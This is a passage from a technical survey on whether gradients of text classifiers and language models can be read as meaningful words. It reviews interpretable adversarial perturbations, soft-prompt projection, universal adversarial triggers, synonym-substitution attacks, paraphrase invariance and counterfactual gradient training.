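Whole words raised a different problem. Changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" should change the classification, so it doesn't count as an attack. The attack therefore allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and it excluded very common words and different forms of the same word. It produced just 41 successful examples under these rules, about 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had got right. In one of them, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a scathing review changed the classification. The rules suit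 an attack, but they exclude the swaps one would hope to find in a readable gradient. Following a text analogue of a robust image gradient toward the negative class should turn "good" into "bad".

### Directions that lead to nearby words

Miyato and colleagues adapted adversarial training to text by adding a small vector along the loss gradient to each word's embedding. This makes classifiers more accurate, but the altered embeddings don't correspond to any words. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built on this method in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018), trying to make gradients readable by allowing them to point only toward existing words.

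The restricted method has three steps. For a word with embedding w, Sato and colleagues first compute a direction vector of length 1 toward each candidate word k:

dₖ = (wₖ − w) / ‖wₖ − w‖

They then write the perturbation as a weighted sum of these directions, r = Σₖ αₖdₖ. To choose the weights αₖ, they take the gradient of the loss with respect to them and scale it to a fixed size. By the chain rule, the gradient for αₖ is g · dₖ, which is the same as the unit-length score. In the example above, "bad" gets a weight of 1.0, "lamp" 0.65 and "great" −0.35, before scaling.

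To show the perturbation to a reader, they pick the word with the largest weight, here "bad". But the model trains on the whole sum, which in the example is about (−1.35, 0.39) and doesn't point at any of the words. The sum also includes a move away from "great", because the weights can be negative.

Computing directions between all pairs of words would be too slow, so Sato and colleagues use only the 10 nearest neighbours of each word and treat more distant words as practically unrelated. Limiting the example to the two nearest neighbours would keep "great" and "bad" and exclude "lamp" before any gradient is computed.

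They expected the restriction to reduce accuracy, but it mostly didn't. On IMDB film reviews, the error rate was 7.05% without adversarial training, 6.12% with unrestricted perturbations and 6.08% with restricted ones. The restricted version also did better on electronics reviews (5.58% against 5.94%), news categories (10.07% against 10.93%) and Rotten Tomatoes film reviews (14.24% against 15.84%). It did slightly worse on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries to categorize, where its 0.99% error was also higher than the 0.94% from ordinary training. The two versions performed almost equally at detecting grammatical errors.

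A variant that used only the single best direction had a higher error on IMDB, 6.64%, which is close to the 6.74% from perturbing the embeddings in random directions. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from the mixture of directions, although a reader sees only one word from it.

Some of the restricted method's examples look impressive. In a positive review, it found a direction from "better" to "worse". In a sentence by a learner of English, it found a direction from the misused "practise" to "play", which was the right correction. The unrestricted method changed the same "practise" toward "UNFORTUNETELY", and in the review it moved the end-of-text marker toward "Analyze". A less reassuring example is that changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" flipped the restricted model's prediction from negative to positive. The perturbation was readable because "that" is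 a word, but "that" has no connection with a positive opinion.

The restriction guarantees readable words whatever the model has learned. The embeddings started from a language model, which tends to place words used in similar contexts near one another, so "worse" is likely to be among the neighbours of "better" before the classifier is trained on any labels. If "worse" is one of 10 neighbours, a random vector might select it about one time in ten. Sato and colleagues report no control with random vectors.

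Their comparison with the unrestricted method also changes both the perturbation and the set of words used to read it. For the unrestricted perturbations, they searched the whole vocabulary for the word with the most similar direction, whereas the restricted weights cover only 10 neighbours. The unrestricted gradient might have looked just as sensible if they had read it using the same short list. But the unrestricted model had also been trained adversarially, and its gradients matched "Analyze" and "UNFORTUNETELY" when every word was available. Two words are little evidence, but they don't suggest that adversarial training on embeddings is enough to make text gradients readable.

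Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, objected to the mixture of directions. Their method takes the ordinary perturbation of each word, finds the neighbouring word whose direction is most similar to it, and keeps only the part of the perturbation along that direction. It then keeps only the largest perturbations, about a quarter of the total. Each altered word moves toward one other word, so the displayed word matches what the model trains on.

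Accuracy on IMDB was 93.54% with Barham and Feizi's method and 93.58% with each of the other two, compared with 92.69% for the same classifier without adversarial training. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns a text a higher probability. It was 117.93 for the original reviews, 119.02 with their method, 122.53 with unrestricted perturbations and 123.86 with the method of Sato and colleagues. This is evidence of better adversarial examples, as Barham and Feizi say, but it does not show that the changed words are a better reading of the gradient, because leaving three quarters of the words unchanged would be expected to keep a review close to the original.

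They also report that, even with the best settings of all three methods, the perturbed embeddings still tended to lie closer to the original word than to any other. Nearest-token projection would therefore return the original review. When such a display shows "worse", the perturbation points toward that word but does not come near it. The same thing happens in the example at a step of 0.5, where the unit-length score gives "bad" but the nearest word is still "good".

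### Vectors that project to almost any text

After thousands of steps, an optimiser can end up far from the original word. This end point is the closest counterpart to the images that Santurkar and colleagues synthesised. The question is whether the words nearest to it are related to the behaviour it causes in the model.

In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) studied nearest-word readings of continuous prompts (or soft prompts). A continuous prompt replaces the word embeddings of an ordinary prompt with free vectors. An optimiser adjusts these vectors until the language model does a task well, without changing the model itself. To interpret such a prompt, one can replace each vector with its nearest token and read the resulting text.

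They set out to find prompts for which this reading is wrong. Their training objective had two parts:

task loss + γ × (squared distance between the prompt and the embeddings of a chosen text, divided by its length)

The chosen text had nothing to do with the task. They used 62 such texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. Each search started from the embeddings of the chosen text, ran for 2,000 steps and usually had γ at 0.01. For comparison, they trained prompts of the same length with γ at zero. The model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, and they averaged the results over all 62 texts and three random seeds:

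| Dataset | Task | Accuracy, free prompt | Accuracy, prompt tied to irrelevant text | Relative loss | Word overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | news topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj | subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
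| TREC | type of answer expected | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

Except on TREC, the projected text typically matched the target text to within about a word, and the prompt worked almost as well as one trained without a target text. One prompt sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy, although its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another classified film reviews, although its nearest tokens formed a line of computer code. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that TREC was an exception because good prompts for it are hard to learn.

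They then tied the prompts to correct task descriptions that they wrote themselves. If a prompt's nearest words partly reflected its function, this should have reduced accuracy less than tying it to irrelevant text did. The average relative drop in accuracy was about 1.5% in both cases.

Very short prompts were harder to disguise: word overlap fell below 60% with four tokens but was close to complete from about 14 tokens upward. Disguising prompts was easier with larger models. On SST-2, the relative loss of accuracy was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters), 0.5–0.7% for the two middle sizes and 0.2% for the largest (1.5 billion). This trend comes from one dataset and from models that are small by current standards, so it is unclear how far it extends.

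They give two reasons why prompts with the same nearest-token projection can have very different effects. Projection maps a whole region of the embedding space to the same token, so infinitely many prompts share any given projection. The prompt also enters before the first layer, so a deep network has many layers in which to amplify small differences within a region.

They measure closeness by the dot product, as many language models do when choosing the next token, and this favours tokens with long embeddings. In the four-word example, the dot product of "good" with itself is 1.0, but its dot product with "great" is 1.2, so "good" would project to "great". The explanation doesn't depend on this, because the regions also exist under ordinary distance.

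The projections also offer slight evidence in the other direction, because where the projected text differed from the target, the new word sometimes fitted the task. In one prompt for film reviews, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and accuracy rose from 51.2% to 53.6%. A prompt for news topics gained the word "Category". These are a few selected examples, and other prompts gained "GoPro" or "Messi", but the words that fitted suggest that an optimiser with slightly more freedom may sometimes move to a relevant word.

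This is strong evidence against treating nearest-token projection as a faithful reading. It is weaker evidence about text gradients in general, because the prompts were built to mislead. A similar search on an ordinary image classifier can find an image that looks like a panda but gets the label "gibbon". Robust image classifiers resist that search, and a language model trained to ignore small changes to each token's embedding might resist the disguised prompts too. The GPT-2 models in these experiments had no such training.

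A viewer shown the perturbation added to the panda can see that it looks like static. But in text, projection hides the corresponding perturbation from the reader completely, because every movement within a token's region displays as that token.

Later work on soft prompts supports the same conclusion, though it does not repeat the experiment. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) explains that learned prompt vectors are likely to lie far from every vocabulary vector, so projection loses a great deal of information, and that the projected prompt loses all of the improvement the continuous one gave. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) cites results that soft prompts occupy regions of the space separate from natural language, and that methods for making them more readable tend to make them less effective. These findings are compatible with prompts that sit right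 beside the words of an irrelevant sentence, because an unconstrained optimiser can end up far from all words, while one with a penalty on distance can find a solution near any text. The nearest words do not explain how the prompt works in either case.

Khashabi and colleagues also argue that gradients alone won't reveal what kind of input makes a model produce a given output. If someone followed gradients to find an input that makes a question-answering model answer "Joe Biden", the input would probably not be fluent or describe him. They infer this from their prompt experiments and did not test it. They say gradients can still be useful under tight restrictions, such as only letting a colour word change into another colour word. As with the 10 neighbours, though, much of the sense would then come from the restriction.

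### Searches that return telling words

A better defence of word-level readings starts from searches that evaluate the gradient only at real words. The optimiser in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) keeps a continuous prompt, projects it to the nearest tokens at every step, takes the gradient at those tokens and uses it to update the continuous prompt. It can't exploit differences between points that have the same nearest token, because the model only receives real tokens.

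Some of the resulting prompts contain meaningful words. For a picture of a campfire under the night sky, the prompt included "milkyway" and "campfire" among strings that weren't words. Prompts for sorting news sometimes included "BBC". But in the sentiment experiments, Wen and colleagues found that neither their own method nor the others they tested produced coherent English. Their prompts reached about 88% accuracy on SST-2 with GPT-2 Large, compared with 80.84% for a bare template and 93.35% for a continuous prompt. Restricting prompts to real tokens therefore lowered accuracy somewhat without making the prompts readable.

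Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) obtained clearer results in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, where they looked for short strings of tokens that push a model toward a chosen answer when added to any input. The search starts from a filler such as "the the the", averages the gradient over a batch of examples and uses swap scores to list promising replacements. It then runs the model on these candidates and keeps those that work best. They also tried taking a small gradient step and projecting to the nearest token, but swap scores led to good triggers faster.

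The most telling results came from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model has to decide whether the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For pairs where the hypothesis did follow, adding "nobody" to the front of it cut one model's accuracy from 89.46% to 0.15%, and the model now classified 99.43% of these pairs as contradictions. Other effective words included "never", "sad" and "scared". A person can easily see why "nobody" or "never" might go with contradiction. The search could have returned any word in the vocabulary, so this connection was not the result of choosing from a short list of neighbours.

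However, it may have come from the dataset. Wallace and colleagues ranked all the words in SNLI hypotheses by how much more often they occur with a label than chance would predict, and "nobody" came first. People who wrote contradictory hypotheses presumably used such words often. Wallace and colleagues then tried the highest-ranked words for contradiction directly, without using the gradient. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" reduced the same model's accuracy to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%. "Nobody" also worked on a third model that was not used in the search but was trained on the same data.

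The models had therefore learned a pattern in the data involving the word "nobody". Word counts alone could not show that a model relies on the word, since the model might have learned to ignore it, but the collapse in accuracy shows that it does rely on it. In that sense the trigger faithfully reflects the model, much as a robust image gradient that highlights the background is faithful if the classifier uses the background. But the gradient contributed little to the discovery. Anyone with the word counts and access to the model's outputs could have found a comparable trigger, and the evidence that the model relies on the word comes from adding it to real sentences.

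A gradient would be more informative where it reveals something that the counts miss. That seems to have happened with SQuAD, a dataset of questions about paragraphs of text. Some trigger words matched the counts. The trigger for "why" questions, for example, contained "because", the word most strongly associated with the text near their answers. But the trigger for "who" questions contained "how", which never occurs in the four words before the answer to such a question. When Wallace and colleagues built triggers from the words that ranked highest in the counts, the best of them did only slightly better than inserting the target answer by itself.

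In a further experiment to find out what the models were doing, each question was cut down to its question word. The triggers then worked every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96.0% of the time for "why". The models were evidently matching the type of the answer to the question word and relying on the words around the answer. A reader could not have learned this from the triggers alone, which were full of stray punctuation and repeated question words. In these two datasets, the triggers were harder to read where the gradient added something than where counting words would have worked just as well.

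The way a gradient is computed can also produce readable words. *Backward Lens* (2024) decodes the gradients of a language model's weights, which show how to change the model, whereas input gradients show how to change the text. In one example, the model is trained to continue "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". One part of the gradient decodes to "team", which reflects what the layer had computed from the prompt, and another part moves the layer's output toward the embedding of "Paris". At the final layer, this movement toward the target is almost automatic, because the gradient of the log-probability of "Paris" with respect to the final vector is the output embedding of "Paris" minus the probability-weighted average of all output embeddings. This holds even if the rest of the model has random weights, so finding "Paris" there would not be evidence of robustness.

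Wallace and colleagues barred their sentiment search from using a list of sentiment words, to avoid obvious triggers such as "amazing". The search then returned "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. It would probably have returned readable words without the ban, which suggests that even an ordinary classifier's swap scores can lead to words that people associate with the class. A classifier that adds up a weight for each word would also give "amazing" a high score, even without adversarial training. Swap scores would resemble what Tsipras and colleagues saw in images only if a robust text model returned clearly more sensible words than an ordinary one when both can choose from the whole vocabulary.

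## Meaning-preserving edits and paraphrase invariance

Another way to carry the image result over to text is to compare whole sentences instead of taking small steps. On this proposal, a text model is aligned if its output stays the same under edits that people ignore and changes under edits that people think matter. This avoids having to turn a vector into words, because every edit leads from one real sentence to another. But it is hard to specify which edits preserve meaning, and a good result describes the model's behaviour on real sentences, which doesn't determine its gradient.

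### Edits in place of small steps

Let f(x) be a model's output for a text x, for example the "negative" score of a film-review classifier. Let P(x) be a set of paraphrases, which are texts that mean the same as x for the purposes of the task. Let C(x) be a set of minimal edits that change the label, meaning texts that differ from x as little as possible but belong to another class. Two numbers then describe the model at x:

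I(x) = max over x′ in P(x) of |f(x′) − f(x)|

S(x) = min over x′ in C(x) of |f(x′) − f(x)|

I(x) is the largest change that paraphrasing x causes, and a model is paraphrase-invariant at x if I(x) is close to zero. S(x) is the model's smallest response to an edit that should change its answer. An aligned model has a small I(x) and a large S(x).

One can also build a text counterpart of the off-manifold ratio, in which Srinivas and colleagues compared an image model's response to noise that leaves the manifold with its response to noise in all directions. The finite-edit ratio below puts meaning-preserving edits in the place of off-manifold noise. It is a construction by analogy, not an established measure:

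average over meaning-preserving edits of [f(x′) − f(x)]² / average over all edits of the same size of [f(x′) − f(x)]²

Paraphrasing a sentence is like adding off-manifold noise to a photograph only in that neither should change a good model's output. The paraphrase is still an ordinary sentence, whereas the noisy photograph looks wrong.

Suppose two classifiers both give "The film was dull." a "negative" score of 0.9, and only four one-word edits are possible:

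| Edit | Same opinion of the film? | Score from classifier A | Score from classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| film → movie | yes | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| dull → boring | yes | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| dull → brilliant | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| was → wasn't | no | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Classifier A's output changes by 0.3 and 0.1 on the two meaning-preserving edits and by 0.8 and 0.6 on the other two. The mean squared change is 0.05 for the meaning-preserving edits and 0.275 for all four, so the ratio is about 0.18. Classifier B has a ratio of exactly 0, partly because it ignores "wasn't", which also makes its S(x) 0, compared with 0.6 for A. A low ratio is therefore not enough without a separate check on the edits that should change the answer.

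Unlike the off-manifold ratio at isolated tokens, this ratio differs between models, and shifting the embeddings can't change it, because it depends only on the outputs for real sentences. It exceeds 1 if a model responds more to rewording than to the average edit.

The choice of "all edits" causes more trouble. A five-token sentence has 251,280 one-token replacements in GPT-2's vocabulary, and nearly all of them are nonsense, such as "The film lamp dull." The denominator would mostly measure how the model responds to nonsense, and a model whose output changed sharply on nonsense would get a misleadingly low ratio. Keeping only fluent sentences would make the result depend on who or what judges fluency.

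### Whether the edits preserve meaning

Most of the evidence about meaning-preserving edits comes from attacks on text classifiers. A typical attack replaces words with near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer, in effect searching a set of supposed paraphrases for the largest response. Some of these attacks expose real failures. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a review that tells readers to skip the film and buy the soundtrack. Changing "film" to "films" changes the classifier's answer from negative to positive.

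In another of their examples, a review praises three people for delivering "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". The attack changes this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's label changes from positive to negative. This counts as a successful attack, but many readers would presumably agree with the new label.

Even a listed synonym can make a true sentence false. *AdvExpander* (2020) mentions that TextFooler, an attack introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), replaced "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer" with "mechanised". Both words have to do with machines, but "She is a mechanical engineer" can be true when "She is a mechanised engineer" is not. On TextFooler's altered versions of a dataset that asks whether two questions mean the same thing, people gave the correct answer only 71.5% of the time, mostly because of poor synonyms like this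 one.

What counts as a paraphrase depends on the task, because an edit can preserve a passage's meaning but change its correct label. Morris and colleagues point out that replacing "why" with "wherefore" may do this when a classifier separates modern from early modern English.

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by two attacks preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the other attack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). *Is BERT Really Robust?* had instead asked judges whether the original and altered texts were similar. Morris and colleagues object to that wording because people may call two sentences similar just because they differ in only a few words.

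They then tightened TextFooler's rules. The embeddings of swapped words now had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 instead of 0.5, the two sentences also had to have very similar encodings, and a grammar checker had to find no new errors. The ratings rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate against BERT, a widely used language model, collapsed:

| Dataset | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
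|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

This suggests that ordinary classifiers are more invariant to real synonyms than the original attacks implied. It isn't proof, because rules this strict also exclude many good paraphrases, including any that restructure the sentence. The word-embedding rule mattered most. Without it, the attack succeeded 52.9–87.1% of the time on these three datasets.

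In the largest human study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy showed 378 people reviews of up to 50 words that nine attacks had altered. Participants gave 71.86% of the altered reviews their original label. They also disagreed with the labels of 11.22% of unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of disagreement. Agreement ranged from 55.4% for two of the attacks to 87.5% for another.

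On average, participants rated how well meaning was preserved at 2.11 out of 4. One attack kept the original label in 86.8% of cases but scored 2.09 for meaning, so a text can keep its label while losing much of its meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found no correlation between the number of altered words and whether people kept the label, so counting changed words is a poor way to equalize edit size in the finite-edit ratio.

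*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025), which trains a robust text encoder called LEAF, cites *TextGrad* (Hou and colleagues, 2022) as reporting that 56.5% of its attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. In the *TextGrad* experiment, four annotators labelled 100 attacked film-review sentences as positive or negative, and on average 43.5% of their labels matched the original one. The 56.5% is the remainder, so it counts changed sentiment labels rather than changed meanings. The experiment included no unaltered sentences for comparison, and *TextGrad* describes it as preliminary.

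Papers that check their own attacks often report better results. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), which used the substitutions of an earlier attack, PWWS, found that people classified 94% of attacked IMDB reviews correctly. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured 74.8% for PWWS itself. Text length may explain part of the gap, since a long review contains other words that show the writer's opinion. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) reports 77% for classifying news topics and 84% for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

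Failed attacks of this kind may be evidence of alignment. If there are only two labels and the classifier was originally right, an annotator who rejects the original label agrees with the attacked classifier's label. Annotators did so more often than not in the TextGrad experiment, but with 100 sentences the result is barely distinguishable from chance. Similarly, when Tsipras and colleagues followed a robust image classifier's gradient a long way, people saw the new class in the resulting image.

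If the same attack produced such agreement more often on robust text models than on ordinary ones, this would be a promising analogue. *TextGrad* also describes attacks on six BERT models trained for robustness. These attacks succeeded at least 89% of the time on the same dataset, but the paper gives no separate human labels for them. A fair comparison would also need random substitutions from the same candidate lists. The two attacks with the lowest agreement in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study take their candidates from a language model that fills in blanks, which may well suggest "brilliant" in place of "dull". People might then change their label regardless of what the classifier had learned.

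Misspellings avoid some of these problems, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose single-character edits. But changing one character can turn "dull" into "full", so they adopted a rule from earlier work that forbids edits that create a new English word.

An automatic rule that is always right may be unachievable. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define a distance as aligned with human labels if every input with the same label as x is closer to x than any input with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify every input correctly by finding the nearest of a set of labelled examples, one from each class.

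Paraphrase tests need less than this, because they don't require all positive reviews to lie close together. But they face a simpler form of the same difficulty. Anyone who knows a text's label and can always tell whether an edit preserves it also knows the label of the edited text, so a perfect rule for P(x) and C(x) would be a perfect classifier of edited texts. An imperfect rule may still be good enough for comparing models, much as LPIPS is used in place of human judgment in the image experiments, but people need to check it.

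### Models that ignore too much

Tramèr and colleagues study the kind of error that classifier B makes with "wasn't". They call an input an invariance adversarial example if a small change alters the label people would give it but not the model's answer. They call the more familiar kind a sensitivity adversarial example. Protecting a model against one kind can expose it to the other if the training method uses a poor measure of which changes are small.

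They tested this on handwritten digits, where changing a few pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. A program made such changes by finding the most similar training digit of another class, shifting or rotating it to fit, and copying over parts of the difference. Forty people then labelled the altered images. When people saw an altered image as a different digit, an ordinary network gave the same label as they did 80% of the time, while five robust networks did so only 27–58% of the time.

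One defence was proven to be at least 87% accurate when each pixel may change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand within this limit, and the network agreed with people on them only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes of this size never alter the digit.

This fits the image results of Srinivas and colleagues, in which very robust models also stopped responding to changes along the manifold. The same could happen in text if a training set of "paraphrases" contained many swaps like "riveting" for "baffling". A model that learned to treat these words as equivalent would pass a paraphrase test drawn from the same source but be worse at reading reviews.

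Even without robust training, models can ignore most of a text. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word from a text as long as the model's prediction stays the same. Because the procedure guarantees a constant prediction, the informative result is how little text can remain, often too little for a person to justify the answer. People were less accurate on the shortened texts than on the full ones.

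A classifier that relies on one or two words would do well on any paraphrase that leaves them in place. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that image classifiers can also rely on a small part of the input. Their classifiers for small photographs made confident predictions with 95% of the image masked, when people could no longer make out anything meaningful.

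Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, masked words one at a time in ordinary and attacked texts and measured how far the model's vector for the whole text moved. The vector moved 1.89 times as far for attacked texts, averaged over three datasets, three attacks and two models. Choosing the masked words at random gave almost the same ratio (1.88) as choosing those with the largest gradients (1.93). The instability therefore seems to be a property of the attacked text as a whole, not just of the words with the largest gradients.

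Masking removes information, so this is not a test of paraphrase invariance. Attacked texts are also harder for people to understand, so a person's reading of them might be less stable too. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study rated the clarity of attacked texts at 2.60 out of 4, compared with 3.44 for unaltered texts. The two models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, date from 2019 and 2021 and are far smaller than the language models of 2026, which may handle rewording differently.

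### Training a gradient on people's edits

Detecting a model that ignores too much requires texts that differ slightly but have different correct answers. A small group of such texts is called a contrast set. People usually have to write contrast sets by hand, since an automatic method would face the difficulty that Tramèr and colleagues describe.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowdworkers to make such edits to film reviews from IMDb and to sentence pairs from SNLI, changing as little as possible while changing the label. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, used these edits, known as counterfactual examples, to train the input gradient directly. If a person turned text xᵢ into text xⱼ and thereby changed its label, the vector from xᵢ to xⱼ shows which way the model's answer ought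 to change. They added a term to the ordinary classification loss that is smallest when the gradient g at xᵢ points in that direction:

1 − g · (xⱼ − xᵢ) / (‖g‖ ‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are vectors that represent whole texts. Teney and colleagues truncated each text to 32 tokens, averaged its word embeddings, and fed the average to a small classifier. If "dull" becomes "brilliant" in a text of n words, the difference between the two vectors is the embedding of "brilliant" minus that of "dull", divided by n.

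They compared this with adding the edited texts to the training data without the gradient term, and with applying the term to random pairs of texts:

| Training | IMDb, original | IMDb, edited | SNLI, original | SNLI, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 82.6% | 55.3% | 42.0% | 59.0% |
| Original and edited texts | 82.0% | 88.7% | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| The same, with the gradient term | 83.8% | 91.2% | 44.4% | 61.2% |
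| The same, with random pairs | 49.2% | 52.0% | 40.4% | 58.6% |

In the first row, a classifier with 82.6% accuracy on ordinary reviews was barely better than chance on reviews that people had edited to reverse the opinion. A test made only of paraphrases might not have revealed this, which is why contrasting texts are needed. Most of the improvement on IMDb came from training on the edited reviews, and the gradient term added another 1.8 to 2.5 points. The gradient term also raised accuracy on reviews from other sources, from 80.8% to 81.6% on Amazon, from 63.1% to 65.4% on Twitter and from 87.4% to 88.8% on Yelp.

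The random pairs are a less useful control than they seem. On IMDb, the gradient term had a weight of 20, so a meaningless target could easily overwhelm the classification loss, and the drop to chance is not surprising. On SNLI, where the weight was only 0.01, random pairs did slightly better than no gradient term, giving 1.3 of the 5.3 points gained on original sentence pairs and 0.8 of the 3.4 gained on edited ones. The direction of the human edits therefore seems to account for most, but perhaps not all, of the benefit.

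The models are also very simple. They average word embeddings, which discards word order, so "good, not dull" and "dull, not good" have the same vector, and an edit from one to the other gives no direction to train on. The IMDb classifier is linear in the average embedding, so its gradient points the same way for every review, and the final conversion to a probability changes only the gradient's length. Training can teach such a model a general direction from negative words to positive ones, but it can't make the gradient's direction at "dull" depend on whether the sentence contains "wasn't".

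This is the closest text counterpart to the work of Ganz and colleagues, who trained image gradients to point toward the relevant class and obtained robustness. Teney and colleagues measured classification accuracy and did not turn the gradients into words. If they had, "brilliant" might well have ranked first as the replacement for "dull", because making the gradient point along a one-word edit maximises the unit-length score of that swap. The readable word would then come largely from the training target, which a person supplied.

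### A trained behaviour or a by-product

The main objection to treating paraphrase invariance as an analogue is that the model is taught it directly. Adversarial training led image classifiers to develop gradients that show the edges that matter to a human viewer, even though it gave them no information about which edges those were. Paraphrase training and counterfactual edits give the model human judgments about the meaning of each sentence, so its later agreement with those judgments is the intended result of training.

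Part of this objection is too strong. Image training also relies on a human judgment that changes below a certain size don't alter the label, and the handwritten digits show that this judgment can be wrong. The effect doesn't have to be unplanned either, since the gradients that Ganz and colleagues deliberately trained also looked aligned. But a single limit on the size of a pixel change contains far less information than thousands of edited reviews, so readable gradients were much more surprising in images.

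A harder problem is that a model's behaviour on real sentences does not determine its gradient. Take again the score 3t² − 2t³ on the line from "dull" (t = 0) to "brilliant" (t = 1). Adding c · t(1 − t), for any c, leaves the score at both words unchanged but changes the slope at "dull" from 0 to c. With c = −5, the gradient there points away from "brilliant", even though replacing "dull" with "brilliant" still raises the score by 1. I(x), S(x) and the finite-edit ratio do not depend on c. A model could therefore handle every paraphrase and counterfactual edit perfectly and still have a misleading gradient.

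Human-written edits also fail the third condition for an analogue, that the readability should come from the model. The edits are readable because people wrote them, and they would be just as readable if the model had random weights.

A fairer test would train a model on one kind of edit, measure the effect on another, and use the model's responses to choose which edits people judge. LEAF, for example, was trained to ignore single-character changes. One could run LEAF and the ordinary encoder it came from on every one-word replacement in a set of sentences, take the replacements that change each encoder's output most, and ask people which of them change the meaning. The candidates would have to cover the whole vocabulary, including near-synonyms and words that make the sentence nonsense, so that a sensible selection could not simply reflect the choice of candidates. If people judged more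 of LEAF's replacements to be real changes of meaning, its training on misspellings would have produced a sensitivity to meaning that the training data did not specify.

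## Likelihood ratios between neighbouring sentences

Asking people to judge every edit is slow. For images, comparing classifier gradients with the score of the data distribution, as Srinivas and colleagues did, can partly replace those judgments. The score points toward more probable images, and a diffusion model can estimate it. Text has no such score because there are no small steps from one sentence to another, but the ratio between the probabilities of two sentences that differ in one token is a close counterpart. Bayes' rule links these ratios to how a classifier's output should change when one token replaces another, so the image comparison can be restated for text, though nobody appears to have carried it out.

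### Why a classifier's gradient can resemble a score

Training a classifier involves no information about how probable each image is, so it is odd that its gradient should resemble a score at all. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, offer an explanation. A classifier computes one number fᵢ(x) for each class i, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

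p(i | x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Bayes' rule gives exactly the same formula if exp(fᵢ(x)) is proportional to the joint probability of image x and class i. Any such classifier therefore contains an implicit model of the images in each class, whether or not it is a good one. The constant of proportionality doesn't depend on x, so it vanishes from the gradient:

∇ log p(x | i) = ∇ fᵢ(x)

The gradient of a logit is the score of the implicit model, and it should look like the class if the implicit model is close to the real distribution. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that the two are close, since adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the implicit model but none of the predictions.

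Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. They trained an ordinary network and three variants: one with an extra term that pulls its implicit model toward the data, one with a term that pushes it away, and one with a plain penalty on large gradients. They generated images by following each network's logit gradient and checked how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class. The classifier recognised it in 59.47% of images from the ordinary network, 72.75% from the network pulled toward the data and 16.40% from the network pushed away. Compared with the ordinary network's gradients, those of the pulled network also looked more like the objects, and those of the pushed network looked noisier.

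This is good evidence that a better implicit model makes gradients more readable. But the plain gradient penalty, which doesn't directly match the network to the data, did best (80.07%). Srinivas and Fleuret don't explain this, and they only conjecture that adversarial training works similarly.

Srinivas and colleagues later made the comparison on robust classifiers. They estimated the score with a diffusion model that takes an image x and returns a cleaned-up version D(x). The estimate is (D(x) − x)/σ², where σ is the noise level, so it points from the image toward its cleaned-up version. Similarity rose and then fell as robustness increased with gradient penalties, randomized smoothing and adversarial training, so the resemblance doesn't depend on one training method. The reason for the resemblance is still uncertain, which weakens any prediction about text based on the analogy.

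### From slopes to ratios

Meng, Ermon and colleagues (2022), in *Concrete Score Matching*, define a score that also works for discrete data. One first decides which inputs count as neighbours of x. If they are x₁ to xₖ, the concrete score is the list of relative changes in probability:

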